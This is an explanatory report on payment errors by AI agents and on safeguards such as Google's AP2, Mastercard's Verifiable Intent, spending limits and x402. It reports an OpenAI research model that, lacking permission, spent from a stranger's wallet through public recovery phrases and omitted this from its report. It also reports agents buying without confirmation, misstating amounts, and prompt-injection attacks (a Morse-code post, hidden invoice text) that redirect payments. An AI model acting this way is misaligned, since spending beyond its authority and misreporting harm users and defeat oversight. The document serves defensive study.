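# Safeguards against irreversible payment errors by autonomous AI agents

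## Why some payments cannot be reversed, and how an AI agent makes a wrong one

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user or a firm. Some agents can now order goods with a stored card, settle invoices from a bank account, or send cryptocurrency from a digital wallet. Banks have long had ways to catch and repair the errors people make when sending money, but most of these methods rely on a person looking at a payment before it leaves and noticing soon afterwards if something is wrong. When an agent pays, there may be no such person. Whether a mistake then causes a brief inconvenience or the loss of the whole sum depends largely on the payment system, meaning the network that carries the payment and the rules that govern it.

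### Push and pull payments

An ordinary payment involves a payer, a payee and a provider for each, usually a bank. The payment system connecting the two providers may be a card network, an instant bank transfer scheme or a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. An agent acts on the payer's side and is usually not recognized as a separate party. The bank or network receives an instruction with the user's credentials and processes it as the user's.

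In a push payment, such as a bank transfer or a blockchain transfer, the payer's side sends the money. In a pull payment, such as a shop's charge to a card, the payee's side collects the money with the payer's permission. Pull systems include a way to reverse payments because payees may take too much or take money without permission. The sender of a push payment appears to have chosen the recipient and the amount, and the rules tend to protect whoever received the money.

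Card payments are the easiest for the payer to reverse. A cardholder who spots an error can ask the merchant for a refund and, if the merchant refuses, dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. The bank may then reverse the payment under the card network's rules, which is called a chargeback. Usual grounds include goods that never arrived, a duplicate charge, a wrong amount and an unauthorised charge. Regretting a purchase is not a ground, so a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong thing from an honest shop may have only the shop's returns policy to rely on.

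Banks often exchange ordinary transfers in batches at set times, and the payer can usually cancel a transfer before its batch is sent. In the United States, the automated clearing house, which carries most such transfers, also lets the sender's bank reverse a payment within five banking days if it was a duplicate or had the wrong amount or recipient. The reversal can still fail if the recipient has emptied the account.

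An instant transfer arrives within seconds, at any hour, and the recipient can spend the money at once. The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it, but the recipient normally has to agree.

A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and its owner sends it by signing an instruction with a secret key. Once the blockchain has confirmed the transfer, the payer has no bank to ask for a reversal. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, but they do this mainly to fight crime and comply with legal orders, so a payer who mistyped an address cannot count on a freeze. If nobody holds the key to that address, the tokens stay there permanently.

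Instant and stablecoin transfers are final, which means the payer cannot cancel or reverse them without the recipient's cooperation or a special scheme. Finality is useful because a seller who ships goods after receiving a transfer, or a bank that lets its customer spend incoming money, needs to know that the money will stay.

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, point out that a language model samples its output from a range of probable continuations, so identical requests can produce different actions. They see the main danger in letting such systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. They propose dividing a payment into three layers. In the top layer, the model works out what the user wants and proposes a payment. Fixed rules in the middle layer accept or reject the proposal. The bottom layer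 settles accepted payments exactly as instructed, without checking whether they make sense, so the middle layer is the last place to stop a mistake.

### Five kinds of error

Agent payment errors fall into five kinds.

- Wrong payee. The money goes to someone other than the intended recipient. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment in which the company's Claude model ran a small office shop, the agent for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. The agent sent no money there itself, but an agent that can invent an account for incoming payments can invent one for outgoing payments.
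- Wrong amount. The recipient is right and the sum is not. The Lobstar Wilde transfer, told in full below, is the best-documented case.
- Repeated payment. Suppose an agent sends a transfer, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sends it again. Payment software commonly guards against this with a unique reference on each instruction, so that the system can discard a second copy. An agent that has lost its record of the first attempt may write a fresh instruction with a fresh reference, and then both go through.
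- Payment outside the user's instructions. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent places the order anyway.
- Payment caused by deception. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, imagines a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The technique is prompt injection: text placed in material an agent reads that makes it act against its user's wishes.

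Deception overlaps with the other categories, since the agent in the invoice example also paid the wrong payee. It is a separate category because a third party caused the error and wants to keep the money. Someone who receives a stray transfer may well return it when asked, while a fraudster has usually planned how to move it on. The law can also treat the two cases differently. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the payer into sending money, but this duty does not cover the payer's own mistakes. Even in fraud cases, the position of agents is uncertain because, as RUSI notes, the rules refer to deceiving a consumer and do not cover cases where the fraudster deceived only software.

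### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave its entire holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for about $320. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post-mortem by the agent's developer, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes the error in enough detail to follow it step by step.

Pash had built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, and given it a wallet holding $50,000, an account on the social network X and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the aim was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and Pash had told the agent to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and put 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into its wallet. When people begged from it on X, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars'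 worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking remark.

The agent's information came mainly from the running conversation, which held every message, tool call and balance check so far, and from a set of files on disk, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to write anything important to disk, then summarises the older part of the conversation. That prompt should have led the model to save the fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens.

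It never ran because one tool call in the conversation had a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and from then on the provider rejected every request containing that conversation. Summarising the conversation also failed, since it needs a working call to the model, so Pash had to start a new session. The files with the agent's personality and notes were still there, but they did not record the existing balance.

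Pash then told the agent to read its old conversations and catch up. From these it relearned its routine of buying tokens and giving them away, but not what was in the wallet. When a user named "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR. It checked the balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

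Pash's conclusion is mostly about memory, and a saved note would have prevented this transfer. Comparing the agent's balance before and after the purchase would also have prevented it, because the difference shows how many tokens the agent bought even if it has forgotten. The amount was also implausible, since $300 bought only tens of thousands of tokens at that day's prices, but nothing in the setup compared that figure with the 52 million about to be sent. An identity check would not have helped, because the recipient was the person the agent meant to pay. His story about the uncle may have been false, as Pash thought, but that does not explain the error. If he lied, the lie accounts for the $300 the agent meant to give him, and the agent's own mistake accounts for the rest.

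Some press coverage suggested a different cause. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent had sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which is what a decimal point three places out would produce. The post-mortem fits the facts better, because Sikder also reported that the agent sent everything it held, and a misplaced decimal point would match the exact contents of the wallet only by chance. A factor of about 1,000 is also possible without a decimal error. If 52 million tokens were worth $450,000, then $300 bought about 35,000 of them and the agent sent roughly 1,500 times too many; at a value of $250,000, the factor is a little over 800. Still, the explanation rests on the word of the developer, who had the logs, because the blockchain records how many tokens moved but not why.

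Pash put the loss at about $450,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Sikder at roughly $250,000. All three figures are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a market price that was moving fast. A price set by small trades does not hold when someone sells a twentieth of the whole supply at once. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes and, by SolanaFloor's account, got around $40,000, less than a tenth of the paper value at the time of the transfer. That $40,000 is a better guide to what the agent could have raised by selling as quickly, and it is still a large loss on a gift of $300. Pash learned of the transfer when strangers began tagging him about it online. The speed of the sale matters as much as the sum, because even a payment system with a recall procedure would have had very little time to use it.

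### Purchases nobody asked for, and an agent that strangers could instruct

The Lobstar Wilde agent had permission to give money away, but an agent can also make a payment when its user has authorised none. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how a columnist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery delivery services, so it could use the cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a minimum order of $20, so it moved to another and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag charge brought the total to $31.43, and the columnist learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

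OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and told the columnist that it had fallen short of that safeguard. The confirmation depended on the agent asking for it, because neither the shop nor the card company required one, and the saved card worked as it would have for its owner. Luitel describes the same gap more generally. A user may have given an agent access to a shop weeks ago, and that access still permits checkout even if today's instruction is only to search. The retailer sees valid access but not the instruction, which stays with the company that runs the agent.

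Because the eggs were charged to a card, the columnist could have disputed the payment. The dispute might have been hard to win, though, because the order came from his own account and the eggs arrived at his door.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an agent spent somebody else's funds. In June 2026, OpenAI staff asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running the app required small fees in test tokens, but the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. After failing to get free tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (word lists that work as passwords) were public, found one with enough tokens and paid from it. The tokens had little real value, so little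 was lost. The case is still serious because, in the logs, the model considered whether it had permission to use the account and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. Better bookkeeping might fix an agent that misreads a balance, but it would not address this kind of error.

It also left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit three months later. The other cases had a similar problem. Operator reported its purchase but gave the price as $19.68. Lobstar Wilde announced on X that it had meant to send a beggar $4, when the request was for 4 SOL. A user who relies on an agent's account of its payments may therefore learn of a mistake late or get the figures wrong. Bank and card statements, or the blockchain itself, are safer sources.

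Fraud against an agent has also happened in practice. In May 2026 an attacker used two systems that act on public posts on X: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the attacker posted a prompt in Morse code that led the two systems to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible, which enabled the agent to make transfers. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it; in effect, anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could spend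 the money.

Bankr said that about 80 per cent of the funds were returned and that the rest was in dispute. Blockchain payments have no chargebacks, so whoever held the tokens presumably had to agree to send them back. A thief with less to fear from publicity might not have agreed.

### How far agents pay without a person present

In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe judged that the use of agents in payments was at an early stage and still limited. Most systems helped people find and compare products, and a person typically reviewed and completed the purchase. But Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature already completed orders for customers on other retailers' websites, and Visa and Mastercard were testing purchases in which an agent acts within limits set in advance. Davidovic and Tourpe also warned that changes which once took years could now come within months, so their assessment may already be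 out of date. RUSI has since reported that the British department store John Lewis said searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5 per cent from 0.3 per cent a year before, though a person may still complete the purchase after many of these searches.

Three of the four cases above in which an agent itself moved money took place on blockchains. Four cases are too few to show how common such incidents are, and those on blockchains are easier to spot because the transfers are public. But I would still expect more of them there, because an agent with the key to a wallet can send the cryptocurrency in it without anyone's approval, whereas card and bank payments pass through firms that can query or refuse them. Cryptocurrency payments are also among the hardest to recover.

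Proposals for dealing with this fall into three groups. The first would use signed proof of the user's instructions, so that a shop or payment firm can check what the user authorised before any money moves. The second would set fixed spending limits for agents, enforced by software outside the language model, and require a person to approve anything above them. The third would make firms bear the loss when an agent pays wrongly, on the grounds that they are better able than users to prevent it.

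## The view that signed proof of the user's instructions is the main safeguard

Tapping a card or clicking "buy" starts a payment and shows that a person agreed to it. Fourez (2026), writing for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, argues that commerce has relied on this visible sign for decades, and that it fades when people hand a purchase to an agent. The shop still receives an order and a working card, as it did in the Operator egg purchase, but it cannot tell whether the user wanted the order. Google, Mastercard, Visa and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, therefore want the payment to carry proof of what the user allowed.

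### The argument for signed proof

Google makes this argument most fully in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025. When an agent makes a purchase, the bank cannot verify that the user authorised it, the merchant cannot tell whether it is what the user wanted or a model's mistake, and it is unclear who should be responsible for an error. Google proposes a principle it calls "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The user should approve a record of the instructions, and ordinary software should compare each payment with that record, so that nobody has to infer the user's wishes from a language model's output.

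A stronger argument, in the security section of the same manual, starts from Google's assumption that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, so every agent is treated as a potential attacker. If so, it makes little sense to put the main safeguard inside the agent, as OpenAI did with Operator's confirmation step. Under AP2, the shop and the payment firm each make their own check, so an agent that has forgotten its instructions, or is following a stranger's, should still fail to produce the approval they need.

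Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, adds that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators all need information about what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it. The rival safeguards need this information too. A spending limit has to come from someone with the authority to set it, and a rule that makes firms repay requires some way to tell an agent's error from a purchase the user approved and later regretted. This is a good reason to want signed proof under any system, but it does not show that proof alone would prevent most losses.

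In an April announcement from the FIDO Alliance (2026), Jalpesh Chitalia of Visa called open standards "foundational to trusted, scalable digital commerce" and described common authentication standards as a way to obtain consumers' consent. The companies making this case also want agent payments to grow. The announcement cites an estimate of $5 trillion in agent commerce a year by 2030, and Google warns that banks may refuse agent payments if nobody can establish who authorised them. Signed proof gives firms a reason to accept an agent's order, so it serves this commercial aim as well as the user's safety.

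### How AP2 works

AP2 relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one character produces a completely different code, so two parties can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing codes. To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to a text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A valid signature does not show that the text is true or that the purchase is sensible.

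In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, Google divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and decides whether to release one.
- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the agent may buy them.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and checks that the payment credential belongs to this purchase.
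- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what the agent proposes and obtains the user's consent. It might belong to a bank's app, a wallet, a browser or a fixed part of the agent's own app.

A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface. Every check must run in ordinary code that follows fixed rules.

The merchant first signs a checkout, which is a file listing the items, prices and total. The user then approves the purchase through two mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and shows that the agent may buy that basket. The Payment Mandate names the payee, amount and card, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, where one is involved, the card network. Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's checkout. If anyone changes a price or swaps an item, the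 checkout's hash changes and the mandates no longer match it.

This division also protects privacy, because the payment firms normally receive the hash and not the basket. Google requires the merchant's signature to include a random element, because otherwise a firm could guess a likely basket, compute its hash and compare it with the one it received.

### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user wants one pair of a particular running shoe, in her size, for less than $120. Two shops sell it, Alder and Birch, and Alder's price is $112 including delivery. If she is there to approve the purchase, Google's example flow runs as follows:

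1. The agent fills a basket at Alder. Alder signs a checkout for one pair of shoes at $112 and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and chooses one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which displays the purchase. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
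5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Alder. Alder compares the mandate with the current basket and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor verifies the Payment Mandate, which travels with the token, and confirms that its hash matches Alder's checkout.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network. Alder signs a checkout receipt for the agent. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers, which ties it to that mandate and no other.

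The mandates in this case are closed, meaning they authorise one specific purchase. The user has seen the shop, the shoes and the price, as she would on an ordinary checkout page. Google notes that a traditional online checkout could often replace this procedure, so AP2 mainly adds a better record when the user is present. Its more distinctive use is for purchases made while the user is away.

### The same purchase with the user absent

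Now suppose neither shop yet charges less than $120, and the user wants the agent to watch the price for a day and buy without asking again. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts two open mandates, which set conditions for a future purchase. She approves them on the trusted surface and leaves. Together they contain these conditions:

- The basket must hold one pair of shoes, with either Alder's or Birch's item number for that model and size.
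- The merchant and the payee must be Alder or Birch.
- The total must be no more than $119.99.
- The payment must belong to a checkout made under this particular open Checkout Mandate.
- The mandates expire after 24 hours.

Each open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. Google recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last an hour.

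Six hours later Alder cuts its price to $112. The agent fills a basket and receives Alder's signed checkout, as before. This time the agent writes the closed mandates itself and signs them with its own key. It presents them with the user's open mandates, and the verifiers compare the two sets. The credential provider checks the payee and the amount, while Alder checks the items and confirms that it is on the list of merchants. If all the conditions hold, the remaining steps, from the token to the receipts, are the same as when the user is present.

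The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs. For example, Alder can see that the user allowed purchases from Alder, without learning that she would also have bought from Birch.

A verifier must reject any condition it does not recognise. It can also report that it cannot resolve a condition, so the agent can bring the user back to approve the final purchase directly. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require this approval.

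### Which errors the checks catch

The table shows what should happen if something about the purchase changes while the user is away.

| Change | Who should reject it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The total is $131 | Credential provider | The amount exceeds $119.99 |
| The agent orders from a third shop | Credential provider, and the shop itself if it follows AP2 | The shop is on neither list |
| The agent orders two pairs, or another shoe | Alder | The quantity or item number does not match |
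| The agent orders two days later | Any verifier | The mandates have expired |
| Alder raises the total to $118 after the agent signed for $112 | Alder and its processor | The new checkout has a different hash |
| A thief copies the open mandates | Any verifier | The thief lacks the agent's private key |

In the $118 case, the agent can sign again for the new total because that total is still within the user's limit. The hash stops a shop from attaching an old approval to a new price, but it does not require the shop to honor the old price.

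The payment firms can stop the $131 payment without Alder's help, but they cannot normally stop an order for the wrong shoes because they do not see the basket. Checking the items depends on the merchant. An honest merchant has good reason to do so, since the Checkout Mandate is the merchant's evidence if the customer later complains.

AP2 gives weaker protection against buying twice. If the agent buys from Alder for $112 and then from Birch for $115, each payment is under the $119.99 limit and each shop sees a mandate that covers its sale. The specification forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. Google suggests enforcing this with ordinary code that controls the agent's key. If that code fails, credential providers, networks and processors may still reject overlapping purchases, but they do not have to.

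Version 0.2 is also inconsistent about how to write amounts. It defines the amount condition as a whole number of cents, so $119.99 becomes 11999. The example printed with the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, while a fuller sample mandate correctly gives 20000 for $200. A developer who followed the first example would write a $119.99 limit as 119.99, and a verifier following the definition would read that as about $1.20 and refuse the purchase. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a verifier that read 11999 as dollars would allow a payment of almost $12,000. Drafts often contain such slips, and this one would be easy to fix, but a signature doesn't prevent two programs from interpreting the same signed number differently.

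The available conditions are also narrower than the instructions people give. In one of Google's examples, a user requests two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has a condition for the price but none for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable item numbers, or the merchant would have to ask the user. Developers can define new conditions, but only if they supply a fixed procedure for testing them, which is easier for a delivery date than for a good view.

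### What AP2 leaves open

The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants or turns the request into a mandate. If the user says $120, the agent writes $210, and she approves it on the trusted surface without noticing, the mandate proves that she agreed to $210. That screen is the only safeguard against this error, and it works only if people read it. The danger is greater when someone has deliberately misled the agent, a case covered in later sections.

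AP2 may also treat a mandate as the user's when someone else has signed it. Google describes two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, and the user's approval produces a signature with the credential's key. In the second, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and then signs on the user's behalf. The second is simpler because the user needs no credential in advance, but in a dispute over whether the user consented, the main evidence comes from a company whose agent may be at fault. Google requires the company to keep the signing key where the agent cannot access it, which guards against a rogue agent but does not remove the company's conflict of interest.

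The roles may be less separate in practice than in theory, because one company can perform several or all five of them. If the agent's provider also runs the trusted surface and the credential provider, as Google allows, one company drafts the mandate, records the consent and releases the card. A single fault in its systems could affect every step before the merchant's check.

AP2 also covers only the purchases that pass through it. It could have stopped Operator's egg purchase only if the shop had recognised Operator as an agent and demanded a mandate. The protocol relies on other systems to identify agents. It also lets a shop reply that it does not support mandates, and the agent may then use an ordinary checkout.

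Google designed the first version of AP2 for pull payments such as cards, with instant bank transfers and digital currencies to follow. It has also published a sample that pays through x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments over the web. AP2 is therefore most developed where chargebacks already exist. A check before payment is just as useful for a stablecoin transfer, because the credential provider can refuse to send the money, but the record is less useful afterwards because the transfer is final.

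Even for card payments, the AP2 specification has no rules for weighing the evidence in a dispute, assigning the loss, or how long firms must keep their records. The parties can combine the mandates and receipts and recompute the hashes to show what the user approved and what each firm accepted. Google expects a card network to compare this record with the customer's complaint. But the specification provides no automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate, which the merchant and the agent hold, so a network that has only the Payment Mandate must ask one of them for it.

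If the agent picked the item number for the wrong colour and the user approved it, every signature would be valid and Alder would have sent exactly what the mandate described. The record would probably help Alder in a dispute with the customer. If the agent had instead bought from both shops, the record would show that it had broken the protocol, but AP2 would not require the agent's provider to pay for the second pair.

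### How the other protocols differ

Mastercard developed its own framework with Google and released it in March 2026. *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, describes a chain of up to three signed layers. The credential provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links the cardholder to a key on the user's device. The user then uses that key to sign either a final purchase, which is valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of conditions for the agent, which can last from 24 hours to 30 days. If the user has set conditions, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and that signature is valid for about five minutes.

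The shoe purchase would work much as it does under AP2, and a one-day mandate would be the shortest Mastercard envisages. Unlike under AP2, the chain always begins with the credential provider and a key on the user's device, so the agent's provider does not have to vouch for the user's consent. Verifiers enforce the amount and payee at the time of purchase but treat descriptions such as brand, colour and size as information only. A mandate can still exclude the wrong colour if it lists the permitted item numbers. Like AP2, the draft leaves out dispute resolution.

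Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But the two overlap, because AP2 also has signed mandates, which share several fields with Verifiable Intent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, instead helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its web requests with its own key, and the shop looks up the matching public key in a directory. The signature applies to a particular website and page, expires within minutes and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard uses the same underlying web standard to verify agents in its Agent Pay service. This fills the gap AP2 leaves in identifying agents. However, the signature comes from the agent, so it gives the shop no independent proof of the user's instructions, and an approved agent that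 misunderstood its user would still pass the check.

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to support purchases inside ChatGPT. The shop supplies the basket and current total, ChatGPT displays them, and the user confirms. A payment provider then issues a token that only that shop can charge, up to a set amount and before a set time. The first version did not require a user-signed record like AP2's mandates. The shop had to trust that OpenAI had obtained the user's confirmation, as would a bank investigating a complaint. The design is simpler for shops to adopt, and it suits purchases the user personally confirms better than those an agent makes alone.

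### Progress towards a common standard

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points for common specifications. According to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google simultaneously added support to AP2 for payments made while the user is absent, and the donation helps Google remain central to the field.

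The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing the payment specifications. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how agents log in for them. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* still listed the specifications as under development and gave no completion date. AP2 version 0.2 is therefore Google's proposal and not yet a FIDO standard, and the working group may change it.

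EMVCo, the card industry's technical body for chip card specifications, has also released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, which merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely share today.

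Several protocols may well survive. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants not to wait for a single winner. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. Until they do, a user may sign a mandate in a format that the shop cannot read. The shop must then either lose the sale or accept an ordinary checkout without the signed proof.

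## The view that fixed limits and human approval should contain the loss

A spending limit works even when a shop cannot read a mandate, because the payer's side enforces it. Proponents of fixed limits expect language models to make mistakes occasionally for reasons nobody foresaw. Lobstar Wilde, for example, lost its memory of its balance because of an overlong tool name. Nobody can list the faults that will come next, but a rule that blocks every payment above $200 works without such a list. It stops a $5,000 payment whether the agent misread a balance, followed a fraudster's hidden text or miscalculated.

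On this view, ordinary software outside the model should cap what an agent can lose, and a person should decide on payments that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse. Signed proof does not limit losses, since a user who signs for $210 when she means $120 still produces a valid mandate. A $150 limit that she set months earlier, when she was not rushing to buy shoes, would stop that payment, but a mistaken payment of $140 would still go through.

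### Rules between the model and the money

Davidovic and Tourpe propose a three-layer scheme that places these controls in the middle, between the model that initiates a payment and the system that settles it. The model sends a structured request with a payee, an amount and a currency, and the authorisation layer either passes it on or returns it to the agent for revision.

Davidovic and Tourpe argue that making the model more predictable does not remove the need for the middle layer. Models have a setting called temperature that governs how much their output varies, and payment firms usually keep it very low. Even then, nobody can guarantee that the model will decide the same way tomorrow, or show a court exactly why it allowed one payment and refused another. People still have to choose the middle layer's rules, and may choose badly, but its software applies them the same way each time.

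The framework also shows why a spending limit has to be set in the payment software. A $200 limit in the agent's instructions belongs to the top layer, where a prompt injection can override it and a lost conversation can erase it. Neither would remove the same limit from the payment software. Nik Pash's instruction to Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes was also a top-layer control.

### What each limit stops

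Developers have seven common controls to choose from, and each stops a different error.

- A limit per payment stops a misplaced decimal point, or a whole balance sent in place of a small gift. It does nothing about a long run of small payments.
- A limit per day or month stops that run, whether the cause is a loop in the software or a thief taking a little at a time.
- An approved-payee list stops payments to accounts that the agent invented or a fraudster supplied. It suits a firm that pays the same forty suppliers every month, and is close to useless for an agent whose job is to find new shops.
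- A single-merchant token is a payment credential that only one seller can charge. A thief who copies it cannot spend it elsewhere.
- An expiry time closes old permissions, such as shop access that a user granted weeks ago and forgot.
- A prefunded wallet holds only the money that the agent may spend and keeps it apart from the user's savings. It still caps the loss if every other control fails, unless the wallet refills itself automatically.
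- A unique request number stops a retry from paying twice, but only if the retry carries the old number. Ordinary software should therefore derive the number from the purchase, for example from the invoice, and not let the agent make up a new one for each attempt.

Combining limits matters more than the size of any one limit. A faulty agent that made the largest allowed payment once a minute for three days would make 60 × 24 × 3 = 4,320 payments.

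| Controls in place | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $200 per payment | 4,320 × $200 = $864,000 |
| $200 per payment and $1,000 per day | 3 × $1,000 = $3,000 |
| The same limits, and a wallet holding $500 | $500 |

With the daily limit in place, the agent spends its allowance in five minutes, and the software refuses further payments until the next day. The $3,000 figure assumes that the software counts spending over the previous 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight instead, a three-day period starting at noon on Monday includes parts of four dates, so the agent can spend $4,000. It can also spend $2,000 in the ten minutes around midnight.

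The calculation covers one agent. A firm running a hundred copies with the same fault could lose $300,000 under the same daily limit, so it also needs a limit on the total.

Suitable limits are hard to set. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, observe that loose limits let large unauthorised payments through, while tight ones block legitimate work. They favour permissions that cover one narrow task over standing authority to use a whole wallet. They also note that an agent can reason correctly about a trade but convert the units wrongly when it writes the instruction. A limit therefore has to apply to the final instruction, after any conversion.

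Some errors pass every control in the list. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, by fintechpov, describes an agent that pays a supplier in a dollar stablecoin. The amount is normal and the address is on the approved list, but the agent sends the money on the wrong blockchain. Many institutional addresses work on only one chain, so the supplier may be unable to reach the tokens. A trial run would not catch the error, because the transfer succeeds. The remedy is to store the address, chain and token together as one entry on the approved list, much as a bank account number is tied to a bank.

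### Payment tokens

The payments company Stripe combines several of these limits in one credential. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the application acting for the buyer creates a shared payment token and passes it to the seller. Like the tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, it has a fixed seller, maximum amount and expiry time, and the application can also revoke it early. Stripe's technical reference, *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, shows a sample token with a $10 maximum that lasts exactly 24 hours. A token stops working once the seller has charged the maximum.

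Stripe's token gives good protection against the seller and against anyone who steals it. It gives much less against the agent, because the agent's side sets the maximum to match the transaction total. If a model decides to buy a $900 coat for a user who wanted a $90 one, it will issue a valid token for $900. The token is a spending limit in the sense of this section only when something other than the model sets the amount, or a person approves it.

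### One x402 payment, and the point after which it is final

Card fees make very small purchases uneconomic, and agents often want to buy very small things, such as one search result or one page of market data. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 for these purchases. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", a reply that web servers have long been able to give and hardly ever used. Suppose an agent wants a market report that costs five cents. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* breaks the exchange into eleven steps, which reduce to seven:

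1. The agent's software requests the report. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
2. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move exactly $0.05 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to that address.
3. The software repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
4. The server normally passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments for sellers.
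5. If the authorisation is good, the server prepares the report.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
7. The server delivers the report, with a record of the payment.

The payment becomes final in step 6, when the blockchain confirms it. According to Avalanche, one of the blockchains that can carry x402 payments, confirmation takes about one second and the whole exchange takes one and a half to two. After that, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*, the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new transfer. A future version of x402 might hold the money in escrow until delivery, but the current one does not.

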